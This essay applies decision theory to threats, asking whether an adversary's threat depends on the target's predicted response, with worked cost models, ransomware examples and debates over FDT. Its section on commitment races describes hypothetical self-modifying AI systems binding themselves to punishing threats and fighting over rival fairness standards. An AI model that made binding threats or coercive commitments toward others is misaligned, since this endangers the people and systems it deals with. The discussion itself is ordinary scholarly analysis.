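# Inferring whether an adversary's commitment depends on the target's predicted response

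## What it means for a threat to depend on the target's predicted response

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other meets a demand. The usual advice to the target, the party being threatened, is to refuse, because paying makes threats profitable. That advice assumes that the adversary threatened because she expected payment, and would have left the target alone had she expected refusal. But some adversaries would have threatened anyway, and refusing them brings on the harm without deterring anything. The problem of telling these two kinds of adversary apart comes up in economics, law and the study of war, but its clearest statement comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims.

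*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself. She wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts, perfectly, what the target would do on receiving a blackmail letter. If she predicts payment, she starts the program, which sends the letter automatically. If she predicts refusal, she does nothing.

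In an altered version of the case, the blackmailer starts the program whatever she predicts, and she may not make a prediction at all. The target receives an identical letter, with the same secret, sum and deadline, and the same program is counting down. The difference is that someone certain to refuse would always receive this letter, whereas they would never have received it in the original case.

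We call this difference responsiveness. An adversary is responsive if her decision to threaten depended on a prediction of how targets will respond. The test is whether she would still have made the threat if she had predicted refusal. The target's actual reply doesn't matter, because it comes too late to affect her decision. The prediction can be simple, as when a mugger sizes up passers-by and lets the large ones go because he expects them to resist.

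A threat can depend on how the adversary expects targets to respond as a group, and hardly at all on how any one of them would respond. For example, a fraudster might email a million strangers, claiming to have filmed each of them through a webcam. He makes no prediction about any one recipient, so someone who would refuse to pay gets the email anyway. But he guesses that some recipients will pay, and he wouldn't send the emails if he expected nobody to.

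*Credible Threats* (2025), a paper in game theory, distinguishes a threat as a message from a threat as a harmful choice open to a player. In Mechanical Blackmail the two go together, because starting the program sends the letter. In other cases, only one of them may depend on the target's predicted response. Suppose a photographer would sell an embarrassing picture to a newspaper without contacting its subject, but writes first to subjects she expects to outbid the newspaper. If she had predicted that a subject would refuse, she would not have written, but the picture would still have appeared. A reputation for refusing would therefore prevent the letter but not the publication. The main question is whether the target's exposure to harm depended on the prediction, and the wording or even the existence of a message is secondary.

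### Responsiveness and credibility

It is easy to confuse responsiveness with credibility, which is the question of whether the adversary will carry out the threat after a refusal. Credibility concerns what happens after the letter. Responsiveness concerns why there was a letter. All four combinations occur:

| | Credible: harm follows refusal | Not credible: no harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | The original blackmailer starts her program only against people she expects to pay, and cannot stop it. | A swindler writes to a man who has paid swindlers before, claiming to hold compromising photographs. He has none. |
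| **Not responsive** | The altered blackmailer starts the same program against everyone. | A drunk on a night bus orders each passenger who boards to give up a seat or take a beating. He cannot stand. |

The case is useful because both blackmailers are fully credible. A target who saw the running code would learn that the danger was real but not which woman had sent the letter.

Responsive threats can be credible without a commitment device. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, a law review article on when threats invalidate agreements, Elhauge (2016) notes that making a threat can change the person who makes it. She may become angry, or her reputation may now depend on the outcome, so she does something she would not have done otherwise. Elhauge's legal test is closely related to responsiveness. A threat is "contrived" if the threatened action would not have occurred had no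 threat been possible; otherwise it is a warning. Under this test, a bank that tells borrowers it will repossess their houses if they stop paying is giving a warning, provided it would repossess even if it could not tell them beforehand.

But the two tests use different counterfactuals. Elhauge's removes the possibility of threatening, whereas the responsiveness test keeps it and changes the forecast of the target's response. The altered blackmailer's threat is contrived because, if she could demand nothing, she would presumably have no reason to publish a secret that incriminates her. But it is also unresponsive, because no forecast of refusal would have stopped her from making it.

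### Four kinds of adversary

A responsive threatener is an adversary who would not have made the threat if they had predicted that the target would refuse. An example is a diner who threatens to leave a one-star review unless the manager waives the bill, but who tries this only at restaurants known for waiving bills.

A commitment binds an adversary's later conduct, here to do harm unless the target meets a demand. A blind committer is an adversary who became committed without regard to how the target would respond. An example is a farmer who promised his dying father that he would tow any car he found blocking the gate, and who will keep the promise whether drivers usually move or argue.

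A malfunctioning system is a machine or organisation that issues or carries out a threat because of a fault rather than a decision. For example, a utility's billing computer might keep threatening to cut off a household over a bill that has already been paid. A reputation for refusing to give in to threats doesn't help against the computer or the farmer, although the household can call the utility about the error.

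An irrational agent is an adversary whose conduct does not serve its own aims. An example is a driver who threatens to ram the car ahead unless it lets him through, even though ramming it would wreck his own car and lose him his licence.

A threat made in rage can still depend on how the adversary expects the target to respond. Rage mostly affects whether he will follow through, and so whether the threat is credible, rather than whom he threatens. An enraged extortionist may be ready to ruin himself to punish a refusal and still have chosen, out of ten people who offended him, the one he thought would pay. Many men who lose their temper with a waiter control it with a policeman. Conversely, a threat made without anger may not depend on the predicted response. A bank that repossesses houses will do so even if it expects the borrower to refuse to pay.

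### What two decision theories prescribe

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from now on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives it the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." By the time the letter arrives, the program is running and nothing the target does can change the blackmailer's prediction. Formally, a follower of CDT picks the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*), the expected value of the outcome when one sets the act to *a* and changes only what lies causally downstream of it, given the observation *x*. The prediction lies upstream, so it stays fixed. The target therefore chooses between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, and she pays. In the altered version she pays for the same reason. Whether the threat depends on her predicted response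 does matter to her before any letter comes. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she would then spend money on a device that bound her to refuse, because the blackmailer would foresee its effect. Against the altered blackmailer, the same device would cost her a million dollars.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs or someone predicts it. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, keeps the form of the CDT formula but replaces the act with the procedure's output, given the agent's model of the world and what she has observed. The blackmailer predicts that output, so when the agent imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. She compares a world in which the letter arrives and she pays $1,000 with one in which no letter ever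 came, so she refuses, even with the letter in her hand. In the altered version, the blackmailer's decision doesn't depend on her procedure. The letter arrives either way and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays, as a follower of CDT does.

Between these extremes, whether to pay depends on the chance that someone who would refuse gets a letter anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. They compare policies, which are rules that fix in advance what an agent does in each situation. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 for certain, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. Their agent refuses, even though she can tell from the letter that the blackmailer mispredicted her response. The two policies cost the same at a probability of 0.001. At 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she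 would pay. (The paper prints this last error rate as 0.011 percent, evidently a slip for 0.11 percent.) The calculation is the same whether a refuser gets the letter because the blackmailer misjudged her or because the blackmailer made no prediction about her.

### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, calls the advice to refuse insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his starker version of the case, the target must choose between ruin and a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can err, and the target is certain never to meet a similar situation again, so refusing cannot send a signal to anybody. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because this target has already received a letter, even if refusers may seldom get them.

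Schwarz concedes that followers of FDT would meet fewer blackmailers over a lifetime, but he doubts that this is the right way to judge a choice. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He adds that anyone who wants to build an agent that resists blackmail could keep CDT and give the agent enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission.

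*The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* argues that the target's decision first takes place in the blackmailer's head, when the blackmailer predicts it. If the blackmailer errs once in a googol (10 to the power 100) cases, a policy of paying almost certainly loses $1, while a policy of refusing has a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. On this view, refusing is much the better policy. This is a stronger answer than the one in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which says that followers of FDT never end up holding the letter, so what they would do with it is irrelevant. That holds only against a perfect predictor, and Schwarz stipulated a fallible one.

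Whether followers of FDT refuse blackmail depends heavily on how responsive the blackmailer is. In a 2022 comment under Schwarz's post, a reader named James objected that they do not always refuse. If some blackmail is unconditional, they pay whenever the demand is small enough. If the demand is $1 and refusing it would lose them $1,000,000, they pay as soon as a refuser's chance of getting the letter passes one in a million. Schwarz accepted that this could happen but replied that in some version of the case they would still refuse to pay the dollar. He is right, but in that version the blackmail is almost perfectly responsive and the target knows it.

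Schwarz also argues that we can't infer that a choice is wise from the fact that the people who make it do well. First-class passengers are rich, for example, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. This comparison fits the altered blackmailer. If refusers happened to receive fewer of her letters, that would be an accident, and refusing would protect no one. But it fits the original blackmailer badly, because she holds the letter back precisely because she expects the target to refuse.

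The remaining disagreement is about whether to judge the act or the policy, and Schwarz himself says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a blackmailer who would not have written if he had predicted refusal. It notes that everyone, including followers of CDT, still agrees that the target should commit beforehand to refusing him if possible. Anyone who accepts this has a use for knowing whether an adversary would, like this blackmailer, make no threat if he predicted refusal.

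### Why the target cannot simply look

The adversary made some prediction, or none, and a letter came. The target can't observe whether a letter would have come under a different prediction. FDT doesn't help with this, because its formula takes as input a graph that already shows what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory." That leaves the target with indirect evidence, such as how the adversary has treated other people whom it had reason to think would refuse.

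The adversary has a motive to spoil that evidence. Followers of both CDT and LDT pay the blind blackmailer, so a blackmailer whose threat depends on the target's predicted response profits by appearing blind. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* illustrates this with a driver who swerves to avoid a rolling boulder, and also a charging animal that isn't intelligent enough to model what drivers do, so an adversary gains by seeming just as unable to predict the target's response.

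Samin had proposed that agents respond to an adversary's actions and ignore what goes on inside it, treating a stone with "Threat" written on it as they would treat anybody else. When pressed about the boulder, he concedes that his agents would swerve for a natural one but hold firm against one that somebody had made to influence them. This seems sensible, but it brings back the question he had hoped to avoid, because the agents can't tell a natural boulder from a planted one by how it rolls.

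The disguise need not involve acting. Another commenter observes that companies deal with aggrieved customers through staff who have no authority to discuss terms. The clerk really cannot negotiate, but the people who wrote the clerk's instructions may have considered how customers were likely to react, and the customer at the counter has no way to ask them.

Another commenter on Samin's post points out that targets have the same incentive in reverse. A target gains if adversaries believe that she will refuse no matter what they do, just as an adversary gains if targets believe that he will threaten regardless. Both therefore have a reason to claim that their conduct is fixed, whether or not it is, so that the other side will adapt.

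## What refusing is worth when the adversary's type is uncertain

A target who can't tell a responsive threatener from a blind committer can still work out which policy would lose her less on average. She needs rough estimates of how common each type is, how well adversaries predict her, and what she loses by giving in or by refusing. The model below illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers.

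Suppose many people could threaten the target. A share *s* of them are responsive. Each responsive adversary predicts whether the target will pay, is right with probability *r*, and threatens only if he predicts payment. The rest, 1 − *s*, are blind committers who threaten regardless. A threatened target loses *d* if she pays and *h* if she refuses, because every adversary in the model carries out his threat after a refusal.

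If the target always pays, the only people who leave her alone are responsive adversaries who wrongly expect her to refuse. They make up *s*(1 − *r*) of the total, so her average cost per potential adversary is [1 − *s*(1 − *r*)]*d*. If she always refuses, the people who leave her alone are responsive adversaries who predict her correctly, a share *sr* of the total. Everyone else threatens her and does the harm, at an average cost of (1 − *sr*)*h*. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

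*d*/*h* > (1 − *sr*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)).

The left side is the demand as a fraction of the harm. The right side is the number of threats a refuser gets as a fraction of the number a payer gets. If the adversary demands 10 and the harm is 100, refusing makes each threat ten times as expensive, so it has to cut the number of threats by more than a factor of ten. Here are the average costs per potential adversary when *h* is 100 and *r* is 0.95:

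| Share responsive (*s*) | Always paying, *d* = 10 | Always paying, *d* = 50 | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | 48.75 | 52.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 9.53 | 47.6 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 5 |

Refusing a demand of 10 lowers the target's expected loss only if more than about 95% of potential adversaries are responsive. For a demand of 50, about 54% is enough. The target needs the most confidence that her adversary is responsive when a small demand is backed by a large harm, which is also when refusing looks most foolish.

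The accuracy of the predictions matters just as much. If *r* is 0.5, the predictions are no better than chance, so a refuser gets as many threats as a payer, and refusing is never better than paying when the demand is smaller than the harm. Even if every adversary is responsive, refusing a demand of 10 is worthwhile only if they predict correctly more than about 91% of the time.

Real adversaries may often be unable to predict a target's response this well. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes it as unlikely that an ordinary ransomware attacker, who encrypts a victim's files and sells back the key, can accurately predict how much the victim would pay. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) are less sure in *To pay or not*, because an attacker already inside a computer can read its files and may infer quite a lot about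 their owner. That helps him choose a ransom, but he learns it only after the infection, so it can't spare a victim who would refuse to pay from being infected.

The cost of paying is also easy to underestimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats too. The model already includes some of this extra cost, since a payer gets more threats than a refuser. To avoid counting the same threats twice, a target should add to *d* only the costs that the model misses, such as those from new adversaries who would never have considered her otherwise.

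### What the arrival of a threat reveals

When a threat arrives, what the target learns about who probably sent it depends on her own policy. Suppose *s* and *r* are both 0.95 and there are 10,000 potential adversaries, of whom 500 are blind committers.

| | Threats from responsive threateners | Threats from blind committers | Share from blind committers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payer | 9,025 | 500 | about 5% |
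| Known refuser | 475 | 500 | about 51% |

All 500 blind committers threaten both targets. But the refuser has deterred nearly everyone else, so blind committers send about half of the threats she still gets.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more extreme example called XOR Blackmail. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor writes to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or the house is infested and she won't pay. A payer therefore gets the letter only when her house is sound, and a refuser only when it is infested. Her policy changes what she can infer from the letter but doesn't affect the termites. Similarly, the threats a refuser receives come disproportionately from blind committers, but her refusing didn't create any of those committers.

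### Whether a refuser should relent

Suppose a target refuses because she believes that nearly all adversaries are responsive. When a threat arrives, the calculation above shows her that its sender is slightly more likely than not to be a blind committer, against whom refusing achieves nothing, so paying this one looks like a sensible exception.

Every threat she gets will support the same inference, so if she acts on it, she will pay every time. Adversaries who predict her with 95% accuracy will then usually expect her to pay, and she will get 9,525 threats instead of 975. Only about 5% of the 9,525 will come from blind committers, so her inference is correct only if she doesn't act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent avoids this mistake because her calculation includes the letters that would never come.

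The effect of relenting on the target's total loss depends on the demand. If *d* is 50, her loss rises from 97,500 to 476,250. If *d* is 10, it falls slightly, from 97,500 to 95,250, but in that case always paying was slightly cheaper from the start, so she had no good reason to adopt a policy of refusing.

There is still a case for relenting, because the policy was supposed to prevent threats and has failed to prevent this one. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the parallel argument that retaliating after an attack does great harm "for no useful purpose", because deterrence has already failed. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism and game theory*, note that a government that has pledged never to negotiate may regret the pledge once terrorists seize someone important enough, because holding out may then be worse for it than giving in.

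Relenting reduces the target's loss from 100 to 50 without changing the number of threats, if nobody could have foreseen it and nobody finds out. But a government that relents whenever the hostage is important is easy to predict, and terrorists who predict it will go after important people.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) asks whether someone whose threat has failed should carry it out, and his answer applies to refusal by analogy. He had once argued that if it was rational to make the threat, it is rational to carry it out. He changed his mind because, once the threat fails, the threatener learns that making it left her worse off than keeping quiet would have. MacIntosh (2022), in a reply, summarises Gauthier's principle that a rational person doesn't carry out an intention when she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. By this principle, someone who made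 a single threat should drop it once it fails.

Gauthier reaches a different conclusion when the threat belongs to a general policy. A firm that retaliates whenever competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The relevant comparison is between how the firm is doing and how it would have expected to do without the policy.

We can apply this test to the refuser, with *s* and *r* still at 0.95 and the demand still at 50. If she deals with three potential adversaries and one of them threatens her, she refuses and loses 100. A payer dealing with the same three would expect to lose about 143, so the refuser still loses less and should keep refusing. If there was only one potential adversary, a payer would expect to lose about 48, which is less than the refuser's 100. By this test she should then pay, which is also what Schwarz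 recommends to a target who will never face such a threat again.

Gauthier adds that nobody can sincerely adopt a policy that might require her to bring "utter disaster" on herself, because the disaster would outweigh everything she gained from the policy. If the same limit applies to refusing, even a committed refuser gives in at some level of harm. A responsive threatener who knows roughly where that level is then has a reason to threaten that much harm.

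### Refusing only those who seem responsive

So far the target has treated every adversary alike. Suppose instead that she classifies them imperfectly, refusing those who seem responsive and paying those who seem blind. She will sometimes refuse a blind committer because she took him for a responsive threatener (a mistaken refusal), and sometimes pay a responsive threatener because she took him for a blind committer (a mistaken concession).

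A mistaken refusal leaves the target worse off by *h* − *d*, the harm minus the payment that would have averted it. If the harm is 100 and the demand is 10, the loss is 90 per mistake, and the total loss is proportional to the number of mistakes.

Mistaken concessions are more complicated, because the chance of one affects who threatens. Suppose a responsive threatener gains *g* if the target pays and loses *c* if she refuses, because he then has to carry out the threat. Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it. If the threatener passes as blind with probability *v*, he expects to gain *vg* − (1 − *v*)*c*, which is positive when *v* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* is 10 and *c* is 5, he threatens only if his chance of passing is better than one in three.

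Cartwright and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for ransomware. They adapt the model in Lapan and Sandler's *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988) of when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. In their version, an attacker gives up once his chance of failure reaches *C*/(*F* + *C*), where *C* is the ransom and *F* is what a failed attack costs him. Because a failed phishing email costs almost nothing, defences have to be nearly perfect to deter attackers. Similarly, if carrying out the threat costs the adversary only 0.1, a disguise with a 1% chance of passing as blind is enough to make a demand of 10 worthwhile.

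Below the threshold, no responsive adversary threatens, so the target never concedes by mistake. She faces only blind committers and wrongly refuses a fraction *u* of them, so her average loss is (1 − *s*)[*d* + *u*(*h* − *d*)]. If she always conceded and adversaries knew her policy perfectly, they would all threaten her and her average loss would be *d*. With *s* at 0.5, *h* at 100 and *d* at 10, sorting beats always conceding only if she wrongly refuses fewer than about 11% of blind committers.

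She can therefore use a classifier that would pass almost a third of responsive threateners as blind, because none of them will take the gamble, but not one that would make her refuse even an eighth of the blind committers. A larger demand reverses this. If adversaries ask for 50, and a payment of 50 is worth 50 to them, sorting beats always paying even if she wrongly refuses most blind committers. But responsive adversaries will now gamble on a 10% chance of passing as blind, because the threshold for gambling has fallen to about 9%.

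The target does much worse just above the threshold. Suppose the demand is 10 again, the target wrongly refuses 5% of blind committers, and responsive threateners pass as blind 40% of the time. All the responsive threateners now threaten her. She loses 10 to each of the 40% she pays, and 100 to each of the 60% she correctly identifies and refuses, because they carry out the threat. Her average loss across all threats is 39.25, most of it from the responsive threateners she identifies correctly. By comparison, she lost 7.25 on average when the classifier was good enough to deter them, and would lose 10 if she simply paid everybody.

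The analysis so far assumes that the threatener can't know beforehand whether his disguise will work. Suppose instead that he can test it, perhaps by rehearsing on people who judge as the target does or by obtaining the checklist her security staff use. He then threatens only if he knows he will pass, so he never has to carry out a threat. As a result, there is no longer a threshold, and he exploits every error the target would make in his favour. The table gives the target's average cost, still assuming that she wrongly refuses 5% of blind committers. Always paying would cost her 10.

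| Chance that a responsive threatener passes as blind | He can't test his disguise | He can test his disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| 40% | 39.25 | 9.25 |
| 90% | 16.75 | 11.75 |

If adversaries can test a good classifier beforehand, it becomes worse for the target, because some who would have stayed away learn that they would be paid. Testing makes a mediocre classifier much better for the target, because the adversaries who would have failed now stay away too.

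This benefit shrinks if the threatener can keep trying disguises. If each has a 5% chance of working and he can privately test twenty independent ones, he has about a 64% chance of finding one that works. The target's average loss then rises to about 10.5, which is more than she would lose by paying everyone. If he can test indefinitely, she ends up paying every responsive threatener and still wrongly refuses some blind committers, so the classifier only harms her. One alternative is to ignore the disguise and yield to everyone with a set probability just below *c*/(*g* + *c*), so that no disguise improves a threatener's chances.

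### When payment may not stop the harm

Paying doesn't always avert the harm. A faulty billing computer may cut off a household that has paid twice, and some ransomware destroys the victim's files even if she pays. Suppose payment averts the harm with probability *k*. Refusing still means a loss of *h*, whereas paying means an expected loss of *d* + (1 − *k*)*h*, so refusing is better whenever *d* is greater than *kh*. If the harm is 100 and payment works 40% of the time, the target shouldn't pay more than 40.

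The target can reach this conclusion without knowing whether the adversary is responsive. Refusing leaves her with a smaller expected loss than paying whether he is a blind committer or responsive, and if he is responsive, it also deters others like him. The same test covers bluffs, because it depends on how much payment lowers the chance of harm. If the adversary would carry out his threat 30% of the time after a refusal and never after payment, *k* is 0.3.

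When payment is unreliable but still worth making, the adversary's type matters again, though the target needs less confidence to refuse. At the original demand of 10, a payer loses an average of 30 per threat if payment works only 80% of the time, instead of 10 if it always works. If adversaries predict the target with 95% accuracy, refusing is then better once about 75% of potential adversaries are responsive, compared with 95% when payment always works.

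An adversary who wants money therefore has a strong reason to make sure payment works. In Cartwright and colleagues' model, the ransom a criminal can charge falls in proportion to the chance the files are lost anyway. They also show that he gains nothing from being able to take the money and keep the files, since victims who expect this won't pay. Some ransomware gangs run a kind of customer service department. By contrast, the heavily publicized WannaCry and NotPetya attacks taught people that paying was pointless, which hurt criminals who did return files.

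The study of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, describes a more reliable arrangement. An attacker takes control of a validator, one of the machines that keep the network running, and threatens to trigger a penalty against its owner's deposit. The two sides can use a smart contract, a program on the network that holds the ransom until the attacker has done his part. The owner can then be confident that paying will prevent the larger loss, so *k* is close to 1.

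A help desk or a smart contract is some evidence that the adversary cares about being paid, but weak evidence of responsiveness, because a blind committer may want the money just as much. It is usually easier to find out whether payment works than whether the adversary would have made the threat anyway, since earlier victims know what happened after they paid. But their reports can be misleading. Cartwright and colleagues expect victims posting on web forums to say only that their files were destroyed, without explaining how the bargaining went.

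### Which results depend on which assumptions

Sandler and Arce (2007), in *Terrorism*, find that a government's policy of never conceding to hostage-takers rests on at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold in practice, and that even its staunchest proponents have broken it. Several of the results above depend on similarly fragile assumptions.

This analysis assumes that responsive adversaries gain only from payment. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* examines attackers who can also sell the data they steal, and finds that never paying may not remove their incentive to attack. Sandler and Arce (2003) make a similar point about fanatical groups, which may take hostages even if they believe the government won't negotiate, because they still gain publicity or martyrdom from a failed mission. The refusal formula still holds if such adversaries are counted among those who threaten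 regardless, which makes *s* lower than it looks. But the threshold for mistaken concessions no longer holds, because an adversary who profits from carrying out his threat has a negative *c*, and no classifier will deter him.

The model also assumes that adversaries predict payers and refusers equally accurately. But a refuser's protection depends on how well adversaries recognise refusers. Suppose every adversary is responsive, and they spot 99% of payers but only half of refusers, because they threaten when in doubt. A refuser then receives about half as many threats as a payer, and refusing is worthwhile only if the demand is more than about half of the harm. A target who keeps her policy secret may face adversaries like these.

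*s* also depends on whose policy is in question. Someone who gets the webcam fraudster's email should count him as a blind committer, because her refusal alone wouldn't stop him, whereas a bank setting a rule for all its customers might count him as responsive. *Blackmail, continued* makes the same point about groups that a blackmailer threatens together: one member's refusal deters less when more of the others would pay. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that everyone faces the threat of ransomware as long as some victims are willing to pay and, partly for this reason, argue that governments should intervene.

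Adversaries can also choose how much to demand. If 80% of them are responsive and predict with 95% accuracy, the target does better to refuse any demand above 25 when the harm is 100. An adversary who knows this will ask for 24. The target pays, and ends up hardly better off than if she had refused everyone. How much he can extract also depends on how dangerous he seems. In the kidnapping model that Cartwright and colleagues adapt from the economist Reinhard Selten, the criminal may destroy the files in a fit of "irrational aggression" if the victim offers less than he asked. With no risk of arrest, his best demand is *a*/(1 + *a*) times what the files are worth to her, where *a* measures how prone he is to such aggression. If *a* is 0 he can get nothing, and if it is 1 he can get half their value. So even an adversary who is plainly responsive has a reason to seem irrational.

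The most doubtful assumption is that *s* stays fixed whatever targets do. The model treats each encounter separately, so it leaves out what adversaries learn from earlier ones. Suppose they learn that targets pay anyone who seems blind. A responsive adversary who can't fake blindness can still become blind by binding himself to carry out his threats before he knows whom he will meet. When he then meets a target, no prediction about her will stop him, so in the model he counts among those who threaten regardless, even though he bound himself only because he expected people like her to pay.

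## Commitments made in advance by an earlier self or a creator

An adversary who expects targets to yield to anyone who won't budge can bind himself in advance, build a machine that issues demands, or send an envoy who has no power to bargain. The behavior the target then faces is as fixed as that of the farmer who tows cars. But the farmer would have made his promise even if every driver argued with him, while the adversary made his commitment because he expected targets to yield.

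The tactic is an old one in game theory. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of the economist's 1960 book, retells a story about two people in rough country who will share a prize if they meet. One announces his position by radio and says that his set can transmit but not receive. The other can't argue with him, so he spends two days walking there, and later learns that his partner broke the radio on purpose. Breaking the radio worked only because the other man would walk. If he had been someone who would wait regardless, his partner would have kept the radio working. Schelling's examples also include a firm that hires an agency to collect its debts, which leaves the debtors with nobody to plead with.

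Binding oneself to carry out threats is different from binding oneself to make them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even if it ruins him, but makes only those he expects to profit from. A target who is known to refuse is safe from him, because he never makes the threat. An adversary who has also bound himself to make the threat is a harder case, because he will make it however he later predicts the target will respond. Writers on the forum LessWrong call such an adversary a rock.

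### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If both drivers are such agents, the first to throw out his steering wheel wins. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before he has thought much about it. If both throw out their wheels before looking at the other car, they crash.

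Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. An agent who predicts her adversary's action and adapts to it has moved second, even if she decided a year before he did. Learning about an adversary can therefore leave an agent worse off in a race to commit first.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, because they could bind themselves much more firmly than people can. He imagines two such systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but they can recommend different splits, and the two systems end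 up at war although neither set out to bully anyone. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people actually build would be that rational. They agree that the race depends on enough targets yielding to "rocks", opponents that won't change course whatever the target does. The open question is how a target can refuse to yield to rocks made to exploit her without being killed by rocks that nobody made on purpose.

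### Judging a rock by its origin

One answer, which a commenter argued for in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, is that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, whether or not anything capable of deciding is left. Suppose a man turns himself into a rock that demands $9 out of $10. Refusing can't change the rock, but the man made his choice while he could still take refusal into account, and it was a bad choice if the target refuses rocks. The same reasoning applies to an envoy, since the target's opponent is whoever sent him.

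The man could try to hide where the rock came from, but the commenter replied that this can't work for everybody. Concealment works only while few people use it. If most rocks were once people who wanted an unfair share and concealed it perfectly, a target who knows this will suspect every rock, even if she can't identify a single impostor.

This is a good argument, but it limits the number of impostors rather than eliminating them. Suppose 1,000 natural rocks turn up every year, each demanding 10 and doing 100 in harm if refused. If targets always yield, they lose 10 to every rock, natural or fake. If they always refuse, and potential impostors know it, the impostors stay away but the natural rocks do 100,000 in harm. Targets therefore lose less by refusing only if yielding would attract more than 9,000 impostors. Below that number, they do better to yield to every rock, even if they know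 that nearly nine in ten are fakes.

It also helps to ask who benefits from the commitment. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that someone who turns into a rock for one interaction, and then enjoys the gains as an agent, was an agent all along. Nobody benefits when a driver swerves around a natural boulder. But the existence of a beneficiary doesn't prove that the threat was responsive, since the farmer also benefits from a clear gate. And an adversary who wants only to harm the target, and permanently disables himself to do it, leaves no beneficiary. The rock's code may not show whether the threat was responsive either, because the same code can have different origins.

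### Yielding with a set probability

Yudkowsky and Samin avoid the question of origins with a response that makes rocks unprofitable without always refusing them. In their main example, the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5.

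| He demands | She accepts just under | His average | Her average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A target who rejected all unfair offers would also remove the incentive to make them, but she would get nothing whenever somebody made one anyway. Under this rule she still gets something on average. The rule also allows for honest disagreement. If the person making the offer sincerely believes $5.50 is his fair share, they still reach a deal about 91% of the time.

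Samin applies the same rule to Chicken. A driver gets 5 if only the other one swerves, and each loses 100 if they crash. The fair outcome is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each, so the one who swerves must lose 1. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin's driver swerves with 97% probability. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, which is less than the 2 he could have had by agreeing to the coin toss.

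In general, suppose the adversary gets *G* if the target yields, loses *L* if she refuses, and would have got *F* from the fair outcome. She should yield with a probability just below (*F* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). When the fair outcome is that he makes no threat and gets nothing, this reduces to the threshold *c*/(*g* + *c*) from the previous section.

To apply the rule, the target needs to know how much the adversary values winning, how much a refusal would hurt him, and what both of them would get from a fair outcome, but not whether he is responsive. Suppose the other driver would lose only 10 in a crash, perhaps because his car is much heavier. Then she has to swerve no more than 80% of the time. If she still thinks he would lose 100 and swerves 97% of the time, he averages 4.55, so he does well by throwing out his steering wheel. If he would lose 100 but she thinks he would lose 10, she crashes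 in a fifth of her encounters when 3% would have been enough.
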